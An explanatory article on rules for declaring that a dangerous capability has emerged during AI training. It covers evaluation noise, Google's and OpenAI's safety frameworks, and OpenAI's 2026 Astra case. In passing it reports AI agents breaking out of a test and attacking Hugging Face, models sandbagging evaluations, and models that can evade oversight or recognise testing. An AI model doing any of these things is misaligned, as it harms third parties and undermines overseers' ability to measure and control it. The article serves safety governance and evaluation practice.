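# Consecutive-checkpoint rules for declaring that a dangerous capability has emerged during training

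## What the rule is and what it decides

A consecutive-checkpoint rule is a procedure for deciding during training whether an AI model has acquired a dangerous capability. The developer tests saved copies of the model at intervals and declares the capability present only when several copies in a row score at or above a fixed threshold. No published safety framework appears to state such a rule with a number, so it is best read as a possible design rather than established practice at AI companies. Researchers who study how models learn do use rules of this form, as do some climate scientists.

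### Checkpoints, capability tests and thresholds

A language model is a network of numerical parameters, or weights. A training run adjusts these parameters step by step on a large body of data, and the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) defines a checkpoint as the complete set of the model's parameters after a given number of update steps. Each checkpoint is a working model that the developer can load and test at any later time.

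A dangerous-capability test measures how well a model performs on tasks that stand in for a harmful activity. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives examples ranging from multiple-choice questions to trials that measure how far people get with a difficult or dangerous task when a model helps them. A checkpoint's capability score is its result on such a test.

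The score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing time and fine-tuning (short additional training for a purpose) that testers use to bring out what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among the large AI developers in this industry body, cautions that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning. It also describes test-only versions of models with weaker safety restrictions, since a model that refuses to answer may still have the ability. A capability score therefore reflects both the checkpoint and the elicitation method. If testers improve the method halfway through a training run, the earlier and later scores no longer form one series, and a count of high scores across the change means little.

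The threshold is the score at or above which a checkpoint counts as showing the capability, and a crossing is one checkpoint that reaches it. Safety frameworks use "capability threshold" more broadly, for a level of ability described in words, such as being able to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy a biological weapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that such levels may be fairly abstract, which is why a developer needs a numerical score to stand in for them. The developer can leave a safety buffer by setting that score below the level it considers dangerous. According to the same paper, the practice in 2025 was to express the buffer in months or in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for efficiency gains.

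### The definition

Number the tested checkpoints 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let S(t) be the capability score at checkpoint t, c the threshold, and k the run length, meaning the number of consecutive crossings that the rule requires. The developer declares that the capability has emerged at the first checkpoint t for which

S(t−k+1) ≥ c, S(t−k+2) ≥ c, …, S(t) ≥ c.

The rule can be applied with a counter. Each score of c or higher adds one, any score below c resets the counter to zero, and the declaration comes when the counter first reaches k. With k=1, the rule is an ordinary threshold. The size of the margin does not matter, so if c is 50, a score of 49.9 resets the counter just as a score of 10 does, and a score of 90 adds one just as a score of 50 does. Checkpoints that the developer saved but never tested do not affect the counter.

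The first crossing and the declaration are both events in the record of scores. Onset is the point at which the model acquires the capability, and no one observes it directly. A lucky score can put the first crossing before onset. The first crossing can also come after onset, either because no checkpoint fell between the two or because the test failed to bring out the capability.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) documents a gap of the latter sort in Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints. An early checkpoint of the one-billion-parameter version ranked the wrong verb, "is", above "are" after the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". Decoding the internal state behind that answer with the fully trained model's output layer put "are" ahead. Simple classifiers could also detect from such internal states whether the subject was singular or plural before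 the model's outputs showed it. A test of outputs alone would therefore have dated this piece of grammar too late. This is limited evidence about dangerous capabilities, because the output layer reorganised within about the first 1% of Pythia's training, and most capabilities that worry developers presumably arrive much later. Information that a classifier can find is also not yet an ability that anyone can use.

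### A worked example

Suppose that the threshold is 50 and that a developer tests twelve checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 31 | 38 | 52 | 44 | 49 | 55 | 57 | 47 | 58 | 61 | 63 | 66 |
| Consecutive crossings | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

With k=1, the declaration comes at checkpoint 3, even though the scores at the next two checkpoints are below the threshold. With k=2, it comes at checkpoint 7, after scores of 55 and 57 at checkpoints 6 and 7. With k=3, it doesn't come until checkpoint 11, because the score dips to 47 at checkpoint 8 and the counter resets from two to zero. A score three points higher at checkpoint 8 would have completed a run of three and moved the declaration from checkpoint 11 to checkpoint 8.

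Whether each declaration was correct depends on when the model acquired the capability (onset), which cannot be determined from the scores alone. If onset was at checkpoint 6, the declaration at 3 was a false alarm because the model did not yet have the capability. The declarations at 7 and 11 were correct but late, with detection delays of one and five checkpoints. (The delay can also be measured as the training compute used between onset and declaration.) If onset was at checkpoint 9, k=2 also gave a false alarm, and k=3 was two checkpoints late. Or the model may have had the capability since checkpoint 3, with poor elicitation lowering the scores at 4 and 5. In that case, k=1 was on time and k=3 was eight checkpoints late.

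A longer run length can also cause a developer to miss a transient capability, which is present at some checkpoints and absent, or no longer shown, at later ones. If the capability had been present only at checkpoints 6 and 7, and every later score had stayed below 50, a developer using k=3 would never have declared it. Whether the miss matters depends partly on whether anyone can still use the copies saved at those two checkpoints.

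Statisticians call the general problem sequential, or quickest, change detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes the central trade-off that raising the threshold on a test statistic reduces false alarms but lengthens the average detection delay. This literature uses "run length" in a different sense from k. In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), "average run length to false alarm" means the expected number of observations before an alarm when no change occurs. It is a measure of performance, whereas the run length k is a setting that someone chooses.

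### Threshold, spacing and run length

The designer of a rule controls three settings: the threshold, the spacing of the tested checkpoints, and the run length.

For monitoring during training, the threshold has to be a fixed number. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked when open models learn simple tasks, using both a fixed accuracy and a fraction of each model's best performance on the task. The fraction works only in retrospect, because a model's best score isn't known until training ends, and it can fail even then. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) had defined emergence in one study as half of each training run's maximum, but a single outlier late in training distorted the maximum. He switched to an absolute criterion that had to hold at two consecutive evaluations.

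The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can locate a crossing. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses k=1 on Pythia models and records emergence as the midpoint between the first checkpoint that gives the right answer and the checkpoint before it, because the true step lies somewhere in that gap. Spacing also determines how long a given k delays the declaration, because the developer has to wait for at least k−1 more checkpoints after the first crossing. Liu and colleagues put the spacing in their study at roughly 20 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that spacing, k=3 would mean at least 40 billion more tokens of training between the first crossing and the declaration. Testing twice as often halves the wait and doubles the number of tests. It also brings neighbouring checkpoints closer together,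 so a third crossing adds less evidence to the first two.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can complete comparisons based mostly on automated benchmarks within days, while closer assessment of a model near a threshold of concern takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. If training continues during testing, the duration of the last test adds to the detection delay. A rule that needs a score from every checkpoint is therefore easier to run with quick automated tests, but these tests provide the least evidence about real-world danger.

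The run length can be set using data that contain no signal. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (2026), a climate study of schemes to inject particles into the upper atmosphere, examines when the effects of different schemes become distinguishable. The researchers chose a run length that occurred in at most 5% of curves containing no signal, which was two years in the main analysis and two to five years in additional tests. To do the same, an AI developer would need score series from models that certainly lack the capability. Howe produced such series for very small models by withholding the training material or the network layer that the capability requires, but he notes that developers of the largest models have nothing comparable.

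The designer should fix the settings before the first test, however they are chosen. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that evaluators should agree on capability thresholds in the design phase and not debate them during the evaluation. This argument applies at least as strongly to run length. In the worked example, someone who has already seen the scores can move the declaration from checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 11 by choosing k, and a company under pressure to finish a training run has a reason to prefer 11. The Frontier Model Forum has a reservation about fixing methods in advance, because testers often discover an experiment's flaws only while running it.

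### Several checkpoints, or one checkpoint several times

Developers can also repeat a test on the same checkpoint to account for variation in model outputs between attempts. The Frontier Model Forum lists repeated evaluation with varied prompts among the good practices for reliable measurement. In the example, testing checkpoint 3 ten more times would help to establish whether its score of 52 was luck. The consecutive-checkpoint rule instead uses the result from checkpoint 4, a different model with more training, which bears on whether the capability lasts.

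Repeating a test on one checkpoint adds testing time, but the developer doesn't have to train the model further and wait for new checkpoints, as the consecutive-checkpoint rule requires. Ten high scores from one checkpoint still count as a single crossing, and treating them as a run of ten would defeat the purpose of the rule. Neither method removes an error that all the tests share. If test questions leaked into the training data, scores may be too high at every later checkpoint, and if the elicitation is weak, they will be too low throughout.

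### Dating emergence and triggering safeguards

Researchers use rules of this kind to date an event after it has happened. Rydel (*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, 2026) trained small networks on simple relations and recorded when they could combine two relations into a third. Rydel dated emergence to the start of the first run of ten consecutive evaluations in which a network answered every held-out question correctly and its geometric error stayed below 0.5. In the worked example, where k=3, the date of emergence under the same convention is checkpoint 9, although nobody could have known this before checkpoint 11.

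The wait made no practical difference to Rydel. His evaluations came 25 epochs apart (an epoch is one pass through the training data), so the tenth followed the first by 225 epochs. In his deepest networks, the median emergence times of the different rules ranged from 1,125 to 1,400 epochs, a spread of 275. But anyone who had needed to act when the fastest rule emerged would have received confirmation when most of the others had already emerged or were about to. Delay mattered even less to Liu and colleagues, because they wanted to know the order in which models learn tasks, and a delay that is equal for all tasks doesn't change the order. Researchers can also work from the complete curve. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits three straight segments to it and takes the point where the first two meet as the point of emergence.

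A developer who uses the rule to trigger safeguards has only the scores up to the present, and backdating the capability's onset does not help. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers that confirm a concerning capability during training may tighten security for the rest of training, change who has access to the model, or add technical guardrails before employees use it. If the capability emerged at checkpoint 9 but the rule is not met until checkpoint 11, the developer has held two dangerous versions of the model under the old precautions.

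How much harm the delay does depends on the capability. The Forum points out that misuse by people with few resources generally requires wide deployment, so developers can deal with it closer to release. For that kind of risk, a delay of two checkpoints in the middle of training does little harm. The delay may do much more harm if the model could take unanticipated actions in a controlled setting or undermine the tests, or if a sophisticated adversary could steal the weights before training ends.

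False alarms also do harm, and how much depends on what the declaration triggers. The Forum says developers may prefer to send too many models for closer assessment, because missing a harmful capability has more serious consequences than extra testing. That reasoning favours a short run length where a declaration leads only to more tests. It is weaker where a declaration halts a training run, which may cost millions of dollars, as Liu and colleagues note.

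## When safety frameworks treat a threshold as reached

A developer's response to a declaration depends on its safety framework, the document in which an AI company lists the dangerous capabilities it looks for and its planned response to each. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is in version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in version 2, dated 15 April 2025. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how the company's practices meet new laws in California and the European Union.

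Google's framework doesn't require a high score to recur at consecutive checkpoints, and neither do the first five sections of the Preparedness Framework or the risk-assessment rules of the Frontier Governance Framework. One OpenAI condition does require persistence, but it concerns the pace of AI research over several months rather than test scores. Otherwise, a single high score is enough to prompt a closer examination. People then use other kinds of evidence to decide whether the model has reached the threshold.

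### Google's alert thresholds

Google's framework centers on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. It sets these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for cyber attacks, for harmful manipulation, and for the acceleration and automation of AI research. A model reaches the cyber level, for example, when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but not severe.

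Google assesses "various checkpoints or versions of a model" but doesn't fix how many or how often. It runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it takes checkpoints after a round of post-training (the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of data) and compares them with the last fully assessed checkpoint. Google bases the comparison on the model's size, origin and general benchmark results, and may add a light version of its dangerous-capability tests. It runs another full assessment if the new version has gained abilities that could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the model's risks.

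Google usually makes this comparison after the training run ends, against a single earlier reference point, so the procedure produces pairs of results rather than a series. Google may test more often if progress is fast. But a developer could follow the framework fully and never have three consecutive scores to count.

Google calls its dangerous-capability tests early warning evaluations. For each Critical level, it sets an alert threshold slightly lower. Deciding whether a model has reached that threshold can involve expert assessments as well as test scores. The alert is meant to come early enough that a model doesn't reach the Critical level unnoticed before the next full assessment. The gap between the threshold and the Critical level, called the safety buffer, therefore has to cover any capability the model could gain between two assessments.

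A rule that waits for several consecutive crossings would need a wider buffer between the alert threshold and the dangerous level. If, leaving noise aside, the capability score rises by at most g points between tested checkpoints, it is less than g points above the alert threshold at the first crossing and less than k × g points above it at the k-th consecutive crossing. A buffer of k × g points is therefore enough to ensure that the declaration comes before the model reaches the dangerous level. If scores rise by 3 points per checkpoint, which is close to the average in the worked example above, the buffer has to be 3 points with k=1 and 9 points with k=3. It has to be wider still to leave time to put safeguards in place. A developer that increases k without lowering the alert threshold uses up part of its margin.

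When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the Critical level, consulting internal and external experts as needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of safeguards. If Google finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the Critical level, it may instead update the alert threshold to keep the buffer appropriate. This is how the framework handles false alarms. Google bases this decision on an analysis of the model that triggered the alert and gives no special weight to the next checkpoint's score.

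Revising a threshold makes sense when a test turns out to be easier than its designers thought, but it also lets a company change the threshold after seeing the score, which defeats the purpose of fixing it in advance. Revision also complicates any rule that counts crossings. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 50 to 60 after the crossing at checkpoint 3 would remove the crossings at checkpoints 6, 7 and 9, so the next crossing would come at checkpoint 10. A developer that both revised thresholds and counted crossings would have to state in advance which threshold applies to which scores.

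Google's requirements for a model that reaches a Critical level depend on the stage of development. For misuse risks, Google requires safeguards against harmful use only before external release, not for internal use or further training, but it makes further development depend on security for the model's weights as well. The framework recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups for the cyber, biological and manipulation levels, and much stricter security for a model that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams. The main harm from a late declaration during a training run would therefore be that the weights are less well protected than they should be.

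### OpenAI's scores, deep dives and judgement

OpenAI distinguishes High from Critical capability in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical one creates a new kind of threat. A model with High capability needs appropriate security during development and safeguards against misuse before release. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, its policy is to halt further development of such a model.

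The Preparedness Framework applies mainly to planned deployments, including agents that only OpenAI's staff will use. It also applies during training if OpenAI expects that a model could pose a severe risk before release. In that case, OpenAI will "select an appropriate checkpoint during development" and apply the framework to it. This wording refers to a single checkpoint, so the test cannot require a result to hold across several consecutive checkpoints.

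The procedure begins with automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability. OpenAI aims for high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few misses). The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior staff from across the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve expert attempts to misuse the model, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

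If no automated test reaches its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. If a test does reach its threshold, OpenAI does not automatically declare that the model has the capability. It decides by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the test was. A consecutive-checkpoint rule would replace this judgement with a count of checkpoints, whereas OpenAI asks for a different kind of evidence about the same model.

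OpenAI's interpretation of low scores is also hard to reconcile with a rule that resets the count to zero after one. The company treats any one-time attempt to elicit a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what users might achieve with it, because prompting methods and tools keep improving. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the capability has gone, and resetting the count gives that score more weight than OpenAI's reasoning supports. OpenAI tests with the highest system settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses. For models that may underperform on purpose (sandbagging), it proposes either an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or a conservative upper bound on the true result.

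### Treating what cannot be ruled out as reached

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is more explicit about uncertainty. OpenAI writes there that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had, and gives this as an example of a safety margin. Google's margin lowers the score that triggers an alert, whereas under OpenAI's, a model counts as dangerous until there is sufficient evidence that it is not.

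According to the same document, some evaluations can help rule out a capability but cannot establish that a model has it. A written quiz about laboratory methods could be one example. A model that fails the quiz is unlikely to be much help to a would-be attacker, but a model that does well might still be useless when an experiment goes wrong. Three consecutive crossings would make lucky guessing a less likely explanation for the scores, but they would show only that the developer had failed three times to rule the capability out, not that the model could provide practical help.

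Google also makes failure to rule out danger part of the definition of one of its levels. A model reaches the Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness when it understands its own circumstances, and can evade basic oversight, well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. Google then needs no further confirmation before it starts periodic assessments of the remaining risk, including the risk from sensitive uses inside the company.

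OpenAI's use of this practice predates the 2026 document. In December 2025, the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk, according to the Bloomberg news brief *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025).

### Tests at multiples of training compute

Earlier commitments came closer to the regular series of tests that a consecutive-checkpoint rule needs. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post about the company's first framework of December 2023, OpenAI promised to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. The tests involved fine-tuning a model for the dangerous capability and examining it with and without safeguards. Anthropic's first policy, also from 2023, set the testing interval at a fourfold increase.

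*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that the shorter interval between tests was safer. In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. A capability that changed a model's risks might therefore appear over a threefold increase or less, and a developer testing at wider intervals could miss it. The inference is reasonable, although in-context learning is a general skill and not a dangerous capability as the frameworks define one.

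Even testing at every doubling of compute is too infrequent for a rule that requires three consecutive crossings (k=3). Suppose a training run uses total compute C and its last four tests fall at C/8, C/4, C/2 and C. A capability that first crosses the threshold at C/4 is declared only at the end of the run. If the first crossing comes at C/2, the third would need a test at 2C, which the run never reaches. Any capability that first appears in the last three quarters of training by compute would therefore go undeclared until the developer tested the finished model by some other rule. With tests at every fourfold increase, the first crossing would have to come by C/16. The commitments to test at multiples of compute made sense for avoiding long gaps, but the tests were too infrequent for a rule requiring three consecutive crossings.

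The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework replaced the doubling interval with tests before each covered deployment and at the checkpoint chosen using forecasts. OpenAI notes there that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. This weakens the case for scheduling tests by compute, because a small amount of additional training may change a model more than a doubling once did. Without the doubling interval, a developer that wants a regular series of scores has to decide separately how often to test.

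METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the policies typically called for tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, also asks signatories to run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. Companies may define these points by, for example, time, training compute or stage of development, and could use them to schedule a series of checkpoints. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a public summary of its approach under the Code, is looser. It says only that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", and it covers models used solely inside the company only in some cases.

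### Astra, from August to September 2026

The clearest public example of these rules in use is OpenAI's handling of Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, before the release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

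On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence as preliminary. By then the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller runs and evaluations provided more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Some of Astra's training and testing already met the new security standard, but Help Net Security reports that a significant number of workloads were on hold until engineers moved them to better-protected systems.

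OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the decision to further evidence and evaluations since the earlier assessment. The company now believed that Astra, given suitable tools, could find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. The same day, OpenAI announced that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI released the model on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the added restrictions included stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints.

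The precautions began 25 days before the declaration. If OpenAI had waited for the declaration before taking any precautions, work on Astra would have continued under the old controls in the meantime.

Astra is limited evidence for acting early, though. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and this had already pushed OpenAI towards the same measures. The August pauses followed both that incident and the findings about Astra. OpenAI also later judged that the first suspicion was right, but we can't tell from one correct alarm how often such alarms are wrong.

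The sequence also differed somewhat from the written rule. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In August 2026 the company was still rewriting it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In the meantime, OpenAI stopped only the work that failed the new security standard.

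### Alerts that pause a training run

OpenAI has also adopted a fast rule for stopping training, but it is triggered by a model's behaviour rather than a capability score. Software inspects the model's internal activity and passes possible problems to automated investigators, which look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to get round safeguards. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the affected activity if they can't. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

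A consecutive-checkpoint rule lets training continue unless enough further crossings confirm the first, whereas OpenAI's monitoring rule stops it unless someone shows within half an hour that the alert was mistaken. The difference makes sense because a model that is breaking into another system may do damage within minutes, while a new capability on a well-protected checkpoint may do none until somebody uses it. An alert about behaviour is also quicker to check, since investigators have a record of what the model did, but they can't settle within half an hour whether a biology score reflects useful knowledge.

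In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The aim is a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify it when the paper was published.

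In its training guidelines, OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack the company's own test environments and find gaps in them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It also recommends that developers track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set "blocking thresholds" for this. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically, and each of several senior managers should be able to veto a run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese technology news report.

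OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. During training, it evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe conduct from a model's reasoning and actions, and it relies heavily on isolation because it is less certain how the model will behave. Like a consecutive-checkpoint rule, these reviews use evidence from more than one point in time. But they require evidence that a model is safe enough to proceed, so weak or missing results hold the model back, whereas under a rule that counts threshold crossings the same results would let it continue.

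Two weeks later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that competing developers share a set of capability thresholds. It suggested basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were sufficient before progressing beyond each threshold, but the proposal doesn't include a rule for confirming that a model has crossed one. Perplexity might need less confirmation than most tests, because developers can calculate it over very large amounts of text, which averages out much of the noise. However, OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, and such a general measure can't show whether a model has learned to build a weapon or attack a network.

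### Conditions that last for months

The only clear persistence requirement in OpenAI's frameworks is for AI that speeds up AI development. OpenAI defines Critical self-improvement by either of two indicators. The "leading indicator" is a research agent with superhuman ability. A model meets the "lagging indicator" if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and does so "sustainably for several months".

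OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024. At four weeks per generation, three months would contain about three generations of models. The condition resembles a run length of three, but each observation is a new model rather than a checkpoint within one training run. The company's pace of research has to last, and no test of a single checkpoint could measure that.

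Anthropic's similar condition for AI research requires a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress that is attributable to AI. In late 2026 the company said it might soon meet this condition. Google's corresponding level requires that its models have already substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, but Google doesn't specify how large the speedup must be or how long it must last. The company may use information about its own progress, as well as test results, to assess whether the level has been reached.

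Requiring persistence makes more sense for a rate of progress than for an ability. One generation of models might be developed quickly because of a new data centre or a single good idea, and only a longer record could show that AI assistance was the cause. But a model that can design a pathogen once has already shown something dangerous, even if the next checkpoint can't repeat it. Waiting also has the same consequences as it does under the shorter rules. By the time a company has observed several months of accelerated research, it may have trained several more capable models, and OpenAI prescribes halting development at that point.

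OpenAI limits this problem by joining its two indicators with "or", so a superhuman research agent would meet the definition without months of observation. A developer could use the same approach with checkpoints, declaring that a capability has emerged after k consecutive checkpoints cross the threshold or after one sufficiently strong demonstration, whichever comes first.

The Frontier Governance Framework also uses the word "sustained", but there it refers to how long a model can keep working on a task. At the highest level of loss-of-control risk, a model can work autonomously for "extended, sustained periods of time", and an example at the highest cyber level is sustained operations without human intervention. A single checkpoint could meet either description in one long test.

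### Acting on one alert or waiting for confirmation

In the worked example, the third checkpoint crossed the threshold with a score of 52, but the fourth scored 44. A developer using a consecutive-checkpoint rule with k=2 or k=3 would therefore do nothing. A developer that tested as often but followed Google's procedure would start assessing the model after the third checkpoint, and the experts would consider the 44 as further evidence. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group could order a deep dive.

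The case for acting on the first crossing is strongest when a model could do harm before its release. OpenAI's Critical level exists for such cases, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that a model under test can do harm. Early precautions are also partly reversible. A company can lift extra isolation or resume a paused run if the alarm is false, but it can't recover stolen weights. OpenAI begins work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. If the alarm is false, the company has done some engineering early that it would probably have needed later anyway.

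Confirming a score before acting on it can protect both the training schedule and a developer's willingness to test, because precautions can be disruptive. Help Net Security reports that meeting the stricter security standard in 2026 took OpenAI substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to its research. OpenAI says that its September pause in training and evaluation came "at a real competitive cost". If a single noisy score could trigger such disruption, a developer would have a reason to set the threshold higher or test less often, and both would make real capabilities harder to catch.

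The disagreement narrows when the first precaution and the final declaration are separate decisions, as they were for Astra. Inexpensive measures can then follow a single crossing, and expensive ones can be held back until there is more evidence. The remaining question is whether that evidence should come from later checkpoints or from a deep dive into the same one. Expert testing in a deep dive has a clear advantage because it doesn't share all the weaknesses of the original test. Another automated score at the next checkpoint repeats most of them. However, a deep dive is slower and more expensive, and its results need interpretation. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and OpenAI relies on holistic judgement.

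A count fixed in advance leaves a company less discretion than a holistic judgement does. An outside auditor with access to the scores could check whether three consecutive checkpoints had reached the threshold, even if the company would rather continue training, but would find it much harder to show that a holistic judgement was wrong.

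## Why a single checkpoint's score can mislead

A checkpoint's capability score can differ from the model's real ability. Testing more checkpoints helps when the error varies between them, because high and low errors then tend to cancel, but it doesn't correct an error that every checkpoint shares.

### The number of test items

A test uses a limited number of items out of the many that a developer could have written. Suppose a model would succeed on a fraction s of all such items, and the test has n independent items that each end in success or failure. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and s, is

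√(s(1−s)/n).

If a model's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of its score is 5 percentage points on a test of 100 items and 10 points on a test of 25. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so this model could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60% on the longer test and from 30% to 70% on the shorter one.

In the worked example, the score of 47 at checkpoint 8 reset the counter, although on a 100-item test that is less than one standard error below the threshold of 50. Chance can also lift a score over the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 45% has about an 18% chance of scoring at least 50% on a 100-item test, and about a 31% chance on a 25-item test.

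In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) calculated such margins for ten language models, using 21 checkpoints of each. The average 95% margin was 0.9 points either way on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 items, but 8.3 points on COPA, which has 100. Tests of models as agents, which involve long tasks with tools, are often closer to COPA in size. The formula also understates the margin if the items aren't independent. A model tends to get ten questions about one laboratory procedure right or wrong together, so they carry less information than ten unrelated questions.

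Testing more checkpoints reduces only part of the error in a score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides this error into data noise, which comes from the choice of items, and prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same item. Their variances add up to the total variance. A model that always solves the same 50 items out of 100 has no prediction noise. It scores 50 every time the developer repeats the test, but it might have scored 45 or 55 on a different set of 100 items. A model with a 50% chance of solving each item has only prediction noise, and its score changes from one test to the next.

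If every checkpoint is tested on the same items, averaging their scores reduces the prediction noise but not the data noise. As long as the model's ability stays level and its answers vary independently between checkpoints, the average of m scores has a standard error of √(D² + P²/m), where D is the data noise and P is the prediction noise in a single score. If the variance behind the 5-point error in the 100-item example divides equally, D and P are about 3.5 points each. Averaging three checkpoints then reduces the error to 4.1 points, and no number of checkpoints reduces it below 3.5. A consecutive-checkpoint rule counts crossings instead of averaging scores, but it has the same weakness, because items that happen to suit the model make all k scores too high together.

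A smooth series of scores can therefore give false confidence because, as Wang points out, a training curve shows only the prediction noise. If the developer drew new items for each checkpoint, both parts of the noise would average out across checkpoints, and three checkpoints would reduce the 5 points to 2.9. But the developer would need many more items, and single scores would vary more because some sets of items are harder than others.

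### Randomness in the model's answers

Prediction noise is large enough to matter even on long tests. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two sets of supporting software and two temperatures (the setting for how much chance enters the choice of each word). They ran each combination ten times, and the highest and lowest scores for a combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's answers repeatable, did not remove the variation, because rounding and the way computers process requests in parallel still cause small differences. Two attempts at a task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies.

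One of these agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across its ten runs. The formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points, so roughly half of the variance came from differences in the agent's answers between runs and about half from the choice of tasks. The same agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. If an attacker can try again, the 52.9% figure may be closer to the real risk than the average.

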